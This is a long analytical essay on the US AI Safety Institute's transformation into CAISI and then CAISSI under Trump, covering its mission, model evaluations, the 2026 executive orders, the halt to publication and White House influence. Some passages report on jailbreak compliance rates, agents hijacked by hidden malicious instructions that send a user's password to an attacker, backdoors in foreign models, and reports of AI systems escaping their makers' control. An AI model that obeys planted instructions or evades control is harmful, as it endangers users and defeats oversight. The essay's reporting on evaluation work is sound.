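Lutnick announced the name change on June 3. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" and credits the president's direction, as Raimondo's announcement had. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." The institute had no power to censor or regulate, so the complaint fits Biden's wider AI policy better than it fits this office.

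The task list below the quotation is more informative. The table compares it with the institute's founding documents, including the 2024 agreements and the TRAINS announcement.

| Subject | Under the founding documents | In the June 2025 statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST | NIST | Kept |
| Work with AI companies | Voluntary agreements to test models | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
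| Work with other agencies | Joint testing through TRAINS | Joint evaluations with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept |
| Guidelines and standards | Safety, security and testing | Guidelines on security, and help with voluntary industry standards | Kept for security; safety not mentioned |
| Risks to evaluate | Emerging risks and known impacts | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Narrowed |
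| Outside partners | Universities, industry and civil society | Mainly industry, as its "primary point of contact" in government | Narrowed |
| Foreign AI | No specific task | Compare US and adversary systems, and track the use of foreign ones | Added |
| Hidden threats in foreign AI | No specific task | Look for backdoors, covert behavior and foreign influence | Added |
| Foreign governments | Align work with allied institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek US dominance of AI standards | Cooperation dropped, advocacy added |
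| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Test environments for outside researchers | Provide them | Not mentioned | Dropped |

The last two rows need some caution, since a press release can leave out work that continues. The evidence that work stopped is stronger for authenticating content, which had also disappeared from the research agreement in March.

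The statement does not define "demonstrable," and how much the center's work narrowed depends on what the word means. If it means risks that a laboratory can measure, few scientists would object, and the center could still test for dangers nobody had yet seen in use. If it means risks that have already caused harm, the center would have to ignore new ones until it was too late to prevent the first harm. The statement gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, so other risks may also count.

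Biden's order defined high-risk models to include those that could escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation," a danger that Lutnick's list does not mention. The center could still count it as a demonstrable risk, since deception can be tested for, but Lutnick did not ask for such a test. His examples also omit nuclear weapons, though the government probably did not mean to stop work on that risk, since the Energy Department is one of the center's partners.

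The Senate had not yet confirmed a new NIST director when Commerce announced the change. Slides that NIST (2025) presented to its advisory committee a week later list Craig Burkhardt as both acting under secretary and acting director. Six of the seven other officials on the slides' list of leadership changes also held acting posts. Lutnick and the White House, not a loyal new director, gave the instructions to rewrite the institute's mission.

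### What the center did in the rest of 2025

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, six months after Trump had ordered it. The same day, Trump signed an order against what he called "woke" AI in federal contracts. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the White House also planned to revise the Biden-era guidelines for AI safety. Under the plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its AI risk framework, whose development Tabassi had led.

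The plan mostly added to the center's work. The center was to lead evaluations of advanced models for national security risks, with the companies that made them and with agencies that had expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. It would look for backdoors and other malicious behavior in foreign systems used in the American economy. It would also help other agencies learn to evaluate AI, and would hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare methods.

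The plan also gave the center a role in some research that the June statement had left out. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was to work with the center and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (how a model reaches its answers) and on methods for keeping AI systems under control. People worried about AI escaping human oversight had long wanted such research.

The center also had a more political task, which was to study advanced Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results where appropriate. Such tests are useful for finding out whether a popular model repeats a government's propaganda, but the plan called for them only on Chinese models, so the results could not show how those models compared with other countries'. The plan was a set of recommendations and provided no money for any of these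 tasks.

The center published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with several from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The center downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own computers. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

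The biggest differences were in security. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given, such as to send a user's password to an attacker. The center also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American ones.

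The security tests closely resembled the institute's work under Biden. The institute tried to get past Claude's safeguards in 2024, and in January 2025, before Kelly left, it published research on how AI agents can be hijacked. The political narrative tests and price comparison were new and served the administration's interest in competing with China. The center stressed DeepSeek's "shortcomings and risks" in the title of its announcement, and Lutnick used the occasion to warn against relying on foreign AI.

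None of this makes the measurements wrong. DeepSeek's models are available to download, so outsiders can repeat many of the tests, except those that used the center's private questions. The emphasis is open to a fair objection, however, because anyone can retrain a downloaded model, including an American one, to remove its refusals. The 94 percent figure is therefore a better measure of how the model behaves as released than of what a determined attacker could do with it.

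The center later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025. It rated the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models. A report written only to promote American companies would have been more flattering to them.

The center also continued to test American models. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the center had tested its ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for a user. The center found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a hijacking attack on the model, which worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic published a similar account of working with the center and the center's British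 counterpart on safeguards for its Claude models.

These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose, but they show that the 2024 agreements still produced real work after the change of name. The center itself published the failures of the Chinese models, while the public learned about flaws in the American ones mostly from their makers. The center's own publications therefore gave a one-sided picture of where it had found problems. Its agreements with the American companies may require it to leave disclosure to them, since they give it early access to confidential systems.

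TRAINS also survived. It had grown out of a national security memorandum on AI that Biden signed in October 2024, and Trump's revocation order had put all such memoranda from the Biden years under review. According to NIST's page on the taskforce, last updated in May 2026, TRAINS kept expanding under the center and had participants from more than 10 agencies. The page does not list what the taskforce tested, so its membership is good evidence that other agencies found it worth joining but weaker evidence that its work stayed the same.

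### A new name or new priorities?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, saw mostly continuity in the change. In February, its president, Brad Carson, had called the reported staff cuts at NIST "a gift to China." In June, he welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name," as quoted by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He pointed to the center's focus on security flaws, model evaluation and risks from domestic and foreign systems. The group added that NIST's work on advanced AI had begun in Trump's first term.

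Carson also had a practical reason to stress continuity. The group wanted Congress to give the center more money and authority, and Republicans were more likely to agree if they saw the center as their own president's project. Carson was speaking partly to lawmakers, though that does not make the description false.

Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School at first took a fairly similar view. On June 4, Carvao (2025) wrote that the announcement confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards while moving the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation." Carvao found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because it promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to free innovators from those standards. A month later, Carvao described the renaming as a pivot from a vision of AI governance that emphasized long-term risks and public accountability to one that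 put innovation, speed and global competition first.

Both wrote before the Action Plan and the DeepSeek evaluation, so they had little evidence beyond Lutnick's statement and the administration's earlier actions. The later documents support each of them on different points. The best evidence for Carson is the company accounts of joint testing, which describe the same kind of work on the same companies' products. The best evidence for Carvao is the March research agreement and the last item on the June list, which assigned a technical office to defend American companies against foreign regulation.

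The center's internal test plans would be better evidence than any of these. If the plans from early 2025 and early 2026 include the same tests for biological and cyber risks, and the later plans add foreign models, then the center kept its earlier work and took on more. If the later plans dropped tests for deception or loss of control without a technical reason, then the shift in priorities changed what the center tested. Records of staff time would also help, because a small office that spends months on Chinese models has less time for other work.

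On the public record through the end of 2025, Carson seems to be right about most of the testing, and Carvao seems to be right about whom the center was meant to serve. The founding announcement promised to serve researchers, civil society and allied governments as well as companies, while the June statement described an office for American industry and the national security agencies. This was a partial reorientation, and the institute's tests had already concentrated on security before it.

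Trump's election may not fully explain the change. In February 2025 the British government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or disinformation, as Meyer reported. Britain had a Labour government with very different politics from Trump's, which suggests that interest in those subjects was falling for other reasons too, perhaps because AI had become more capable and governments more anxious about competition. The comparison is rough, since Britain had also changed governments in 2024 and may have wanted to please Washington. The British change did not include an instruction to fight foreign regulation, so that part of the American change probably came from the administration.

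The outcome also fits Moe's account of how presidents treat what they inherit. The administration could have closed the institute in February 2025, when the director had just left and Trump had already revoked the order that the institute was meant to support. Instead it kept the staff, whose ability to test models would have taken a long time to rebuild, and gave them different work. Their expertise was useful to a president who wanted to know what Chinese AI could do. MeriTalk reported at the time that Lutnick did not mean to abandon safety concerns.

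### Attempts to write the center into law

Before Trump's return, members of Congress had tried to establish the institute in law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk, but it did not become law. A bipartisan House task force also made recommendations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had helped lead the task force, later drew on them for his own bill, MeriTalk reported.

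Congress next named the center in the explanatory text for the fiscal 2026 spending law. The text, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the center. Congress had set the same ceiling for the institute in fiscal 2024, although the center now had more to do. A House letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked appropriators to keep supporting NIST's AI work the following year.

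Several bills in 2026 would go further and write the center into law. In February, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced their bill with the center's new name, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, put the center in the opening section of the House's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte also sponsored a bill on the center alone.

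| Bill | Progress | Money for the center |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Reintroduced in the Senate in February 2026 | No figure announced at reintroduction |
| American Leadership in AI Act | House text from April 2026 | No figure in its opening section headings |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in June 2026 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved by the House Science Committee in June 2026 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 |

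The narrow bill got furthest that summer. It had five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and the committee approved it on June 25, a week after its introduction. Roll Call (2026) reported that the vote was unanimous and that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted to increase the $20 million. These figures authorize what Congress may fund, and the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money each year.

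Obernolte thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed at a House hearing in January 2026 that it would benefit from more resources. FedScoop reported that the larger draft includes the $100 million but would also override state AI laws for three years. The override makes the draft much more controversial than a bill about one office, so members who want a permanent center may still oppose it.

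The bills also show how much of the 2025 change Congress was willing to accept. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would add the center to a 2020 law on national AI research and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Democrats on the committee voted for that name, which leaves out "safety." The larger draft would have the center monitor foreign competitors, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Lutnick had already given the center a similar task.

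A statute would make the center harder to close or rename, but not necessarily make its findings more independent. Under the larger draft, the commerce secretary would appoint the director, so a future secretary could still choose someone who shared the president's priorities. That director would decide which of the center's legal duties to start on first.

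## Leadership, publication and White House control of the center in 2026

While Congress considered bills to make the center permanent, the administration changed who ran it, what it published and possibly whom it answered to. Published orders and named spokespeople confirm some of these changes, but the only evidence for others is what unnamed sources told reporters.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
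|---|---|---|
| April | The Commerce Department chooses Collin Burns as director, then Chris Fall | Commerce confirmed Fall; accounts of why Burns left differ |
| June 2 | Trump signs an order on AI security | Published text |
| Early June | News breaks that officials have told the center to stop publishing evaluations | Unnamed sources |
| July 20 | Commerce confirms Fall's resignation and names Arvind Raman acting director | Named spokespeople |
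| August | The White House finalizes a framework for testing advanced models | News reports; text not released |
| September 29 | Trump signs an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" | Published text |
| Early October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Trump's announcement |
| By November 8 | Center officials receive a request to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |
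| November 24 | The center, under a new name, asks for comments on a draft about testing methods | NIST's website |

### Burns, Fall and Raman

Collin Burns had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. In April the Commerce Department chose him to direct the center, but dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still in the process of joining. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

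According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns had to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a legal battle with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk.

The two accounts are compatible, because a department may change direction when the White House objects. Burns's LinkedIn profile listed his job at Anthropic, so if the White House learned of it only after Commerce had chosen him, it must not have vetted him much beforehand.

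The White House could also have had a less political reason for rejecting Burns. He would have overseen tests of models from his recent employer and its competitors, which might have worried any administration. But Commerce presumably knew where he had worked when it chose him, and agencies often deal with such conflicts by keeping an official out of particular decisions. If the Post is right, this was politicization, since the White House rejected a technical expert because of his ties to a company it was fighting.

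Fall's record, however, fits what Moe called responsive competence better than it fits patronage. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit technology research organization. Burns probably knew more about how advanced models work, but Fall knew more about managing government science and had already served under Trump.

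The Commerce Department fills the directorship itself, without a presidential nomination or Senate approval, as it did when Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly in 2024. The department did not give the post's civil service category in its statements about Burns and Fall, so it is unclear whether either man was to be a noncareer senior executive. In practice, the job has worked like a political appointment. The department chose a director from outside and replaced him within days, and the White House was apparently able to block the choice.

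Fall was director for about three months. A Commerce official told reporters that his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Civil service rules allow limited-term executive appointments, so this is possible. But when Commerce announced Fall's appointment in April, it called him "the next Director" and did not describe the appointment as temporary in its statement to reporters. The June order on AI security and the reported halt to publication both came during his tenure, but there is no public evidence that he left because of either.

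Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting head of the center. Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026), and had been sworn in at the agency only three weeks before. In July, Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none on November 8. Raman could do both jobs indefinitely because the center's top post does not need Senate approval.

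Raman's appointment does not look like politicization, since he is an academic engineer and the center was already part of the agency he runs. The vacancy looks more like ordinary disorder, but research on vacancies elsewhere suggests that it can still weaken the center. A director who also runs the rest of NIST has less time to defend the center when other officials want to take over its work.

### The June order on AI security

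By the spring of 2026, advanced models had become good enough at hacking to worry the security agencies. Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organizations because of what the model could do in a cyberattack. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using the model even though Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a risk.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after postponing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Much of the order concerns defending government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities. Section 3, which matters most for the center, sets up a new system for testing advanced models.

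*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations. The departments were the Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency). The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

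The three departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which an AI company could ask the government whether a model in development was likely to be covered. The company could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

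The order does not mention the center. It requires the three departments to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the system. The NSA director must consult the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, who both work in the White House, before deciding whether a particular model is covered, but is not required to consult Commerce.

This was a large change from the administration's July 2025 plan, which had put the center in charge of evaluating advanced models for national security risks. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. The Journal's sources described the order as a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

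The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it did not change the center's tests for biological and chemical dangers. Involving the NSA was also defensible, because it has far more experience with offensive hacking than a standards agency and can handle secret information about it. The order centralized control in a limited way, by moving decisions from one department to others and giving White House officials a formal part in them. This fits Rudalevige's findings on legislation, since the policy was new and involved several departments.

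### The halt to publication

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. The Journal cited multiple people familiar with the matter, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Gizmodo's account of the Journal's reporting names Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

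Cairncross heads the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the Executive Office of the President. Congress created the office in 2021 to coordinate the government's response to cyber threats. An article in Lawfare notes that his background differs markedly from his predecessors' and expresses doubt that his office was driving the administration's response to Mythos. The reported instruction may therefore have come from a wider group of officials, with Cairncross as one of several people who delivered it.

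The security argument for a halt is that a detailed report on which model is best at finding software flaws would help attackers as well as defenders. Attackers could learn from it which model to use and roughly what it can do. If the government was about to classify its new cyber benchmarks, it would make little sense for another office to publish results from similar tests.

That argument is weaker for some of the center's other work. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's models, so keeping an evaluation of them secret protects little. Under the 2025 plan, the center was also supposed to publish its findings on Chinese political messaging where appropriate. It is unclear whether the halt covered those findings. A narrower instruction could have kept sensitive methods and results secret while letting the center publish the rest.

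Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presents publication as a way to keep the country's lead in AI. Budd did not address the letter to the commerce secretary, who is legally responsible for the center. He evidently thought the decision belonged to the White House, or at least that the White House could reverse it.

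If Cairncross did give the instruction, it is the clearest example of centralization in the center's history, because a White House official decided what an office inside Commerce could publish. Kagan and her critics would disagree about whether a president may make that decision for a secretary. The disagreement would matter little in practice if Lutnick accepted the instruction, since he could have given the same order himself.

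The center continued testing. In the summer, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their potential use in cyberattacks, then lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong," according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

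That episode also shows a drawback of the halt. The public heard about the center's conclusion from Anthropic, whose models the center had tested and which badly wanted the controls lifted at the time. Anthropic may have described the findings accurately, but without a report from the center, outsiders could not see which attacks the testers had tried or whether they had expressed reservations.

The halt probably covered less than some later descriptions suggest. A story in early November said the center had stopped publishing its research. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the center wanted public comments on a draft about how to measure uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone trying to do a task, such as making a weapon. The draft is compatible with a ban on publishing results for particular models, but it shows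 that the center could still publish some technical work.

### A testing framework that nobody outside could read

The 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework fell on August 1. On August 5, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret safety measures that the White House was working out with AI companies. Lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc." The companies were offering ideas that would let them keep getting federal contracts.

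The White House finalized the framework that month but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News. The June order gives only an outline and does not specify how the government would choose trusted partners, what it could do with a model during the 30 days, or whether the center's staff would run any of the tests.

Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that is also challenging Schedule Policy/Career, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides reached an agreement in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later sent the group a letter declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

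Some secrecy is reasonable. The order classifies the benchmarks, and companies will not share unreleased models with a government that might expose their trade secrets. There is less reason to keep the terms of a voluntary agreement secret. In 2024 the institute publicly described what its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered. A similar summary of the 2026 framework would have shown the public which agencies did the testing, and it would not have helped an attacker.

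The government is more open about other products. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, notes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. The AI center cannot set binding standards, so publishing results was its main way of influencing companies that did not want to cooperate, because a bad result could embarrass them or put off their customers.

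The secrecy around the framework is evidence of centralization, because a White House office controlled the records and answered the request for them. It is weak evidence that anyone politicized the tests, because a government would keep the framework secret whether it wanted to hide inconvenient results or feared a serious cyberattack. Trump also relied heavily on the companies. In September, after reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, he asked leading firms for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether they were complying.

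Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council on September 23 that governments should avoid new international bodies that could constrain innovation, and he pointed to American work on testing and evaluating models. That work would be a more convincing argument against international oversight if other countries could see some of the results.

### From "artificial" to "super"

On September 29 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It directs executive departments and agencies, as far as the law permits, to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials. The order's stated reason is that today's most advanced systems do much more than imitate human intelligence.

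The order defines "Super Intelligence" using the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, which would include a program that recommends films. AI researchers and companies normally use "superintelligence" to mean a still hypothetical system that outperforms the best human minds in virtually every field.

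The order does not change the wording of statutes or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations, contracts, grants or other documents, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. The same systems remain subject to the same federal laws. The firm warns of practical problems if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own rules. NIST is particularly exposed because it writes voluntary standards meant for use outside the federal government.

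*AI by any other name?* (Dickey) explains that Kratsios had 60 days to submit proposed legislation with a federal definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to existing laws that refer to AI. The deadline was November 28. It is unclear whether he met it, because a draft can reach the president without becoming public. On December 6, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still used the borrowed AI definition to define "super intelligence."

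By the afternoon after Trump signed the order, NIST had changed the title of its main AI page, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*. The page now describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts" in research, testing and standards. NIST also posted a statement saying that it "is working to update its communications" to include the new term.

The center then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The news story of November 8 used this name, as did NIST's announcement of November 24. Replacing only "AI" with "SI" would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation," but the new name also puts innovation ahead of standards. Its acronym is very close to the old one. NIST's statement was about its communications and gave the center no new duties, whereas Lutnick had published a list of tasks when he announced the previous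 name in June 2025.

The name can still confuse readers of technical work. In the November draft, "SI-driven uplift" means help from AI systems in general, but a reader could easily take it to mean help from a machine smarter than any human. If the center ever has to report that a model has reached superintelligence in the usual sense, it will need another term.

Other agencies also had to adjust. Dinner (2026) reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that internal documents and meeting recordings show top NASA officials pressing staff to speed up the changes, while some employees raised concerns. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has the old term in its title. Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

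Agencies mostly complied, but inconsistently. Giella found that the State Department describes its AI supply chain program as a flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times further down the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. These look like leftovers from old text and existing project titles rather than resistance. Trump, however, called people who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

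The order did not bind people outside the executive branch. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence." Representative Ted Lieu, whose bill would write the center into law, predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for models at or near superintelligence. The House Science Committee's bill keeps "AI" in the center's name, and if Congress passed it, that name would become the legal one regardless of the order.

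The renaming is unilateral action, since Trump changed the government's vocabulary without a vote in Congress. It is not politicization or centralization in Moe's sense, because the order did not put new appointees in the center or move decisions about testing to the White House. As evidence of presidential control, it mainly shows that agencies will quickly carry out an instruction that is easy to follow and check.

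### The Super Intelligence Force and the line to the White House

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force," according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He had met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies the week before. The task force would coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it.

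A task force like this is a standard response to a problem that involves many departments. By October, Treasury, the NSA, Homeland Security, Commerce and at least two White House offices had some part in AI security, and lawmakers had complained that the strategy was improvised. The task force is a form of centralization, but it may also have been an attempt to resolve the kind of overlap that officials had complained about in June.

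The task force is harder to classify because Clayton, as director of national intelligence, runs an agency and is not on the White House staff. The president used one agency head to coordinate the others, which combines the two strategies that Nathan thought presidents had to choose between. This choice also put an intelligence official at the top of AI policy, and intelligence agencies publish much less than standards agencies do.

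The most serious report about the center's independence came on November 8, when two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, and said the conversations were ongoing. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force and had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on the risks.

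Two anonymous sources are enough to take the report seriously, but it omits many details, including which White House office was involved. An informal link to Cairncross's office would connect the center to an official who reportedly stopped its publications, while a link to Kratsios's office would connect it to someone who had told Congress that the center would benefit from more resources. It is also unclear whether "reporting" meant sharing test results, receiving assignments or getting approval for what the center wrote.

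Under an informal arrangement, the official chain of command still runs through NIST and Commerce, so there may be no order for Congress to request or a court to review. If a White House aide phones to ask for a softer conclusion, the final report may not show it. Raman could also find the center harder to manage, as Nixon's cabinet secretaries found their departments when White House aides went directly to their staff.

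Critics fear that the White House could have findings on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy, which is close to the traditional idea of neutral competence. The Associated Press story gives no example of an altered finding.

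Others argue that being closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more funding, ABC News reports. Its current budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, although the United States has by far the larger AI industry. The center has also lost staff. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

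The hope has some basis. In June the center lost the lead on cyber testing to agencies with more powerful backers, and an office with an acting director and no statute of its own is in a weak position to win such disputes. A regular channel to the White House might have given the center a say earlier. White House officials are also more likely to defend the budget of an office whose work they use.

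But more money would have to come from Congress, where several of the center's supporters want it to publish more. Budd asked for that in June, and other members asked in August why the reports had stopped. If those members believe that White House aides approve the center's findings, they may attach conditions to new money or spend it elsewhere.

Informal reporting to the White House fits centralization better than politicization, because it would bring the existing staff closer to the White House without replacing them. The Burns episode, if the Post's account is right, was politicization. Together, the two would give the White House influence over both the choice of director and the center's work. New security threats could explain why the White House wanted the center's results sooner and more often, but not why the reporting needed to be informal. Trump or Lutnick could have ordered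 the center in writing to brief the White House and kept NIST in charge of the center's conclusions.
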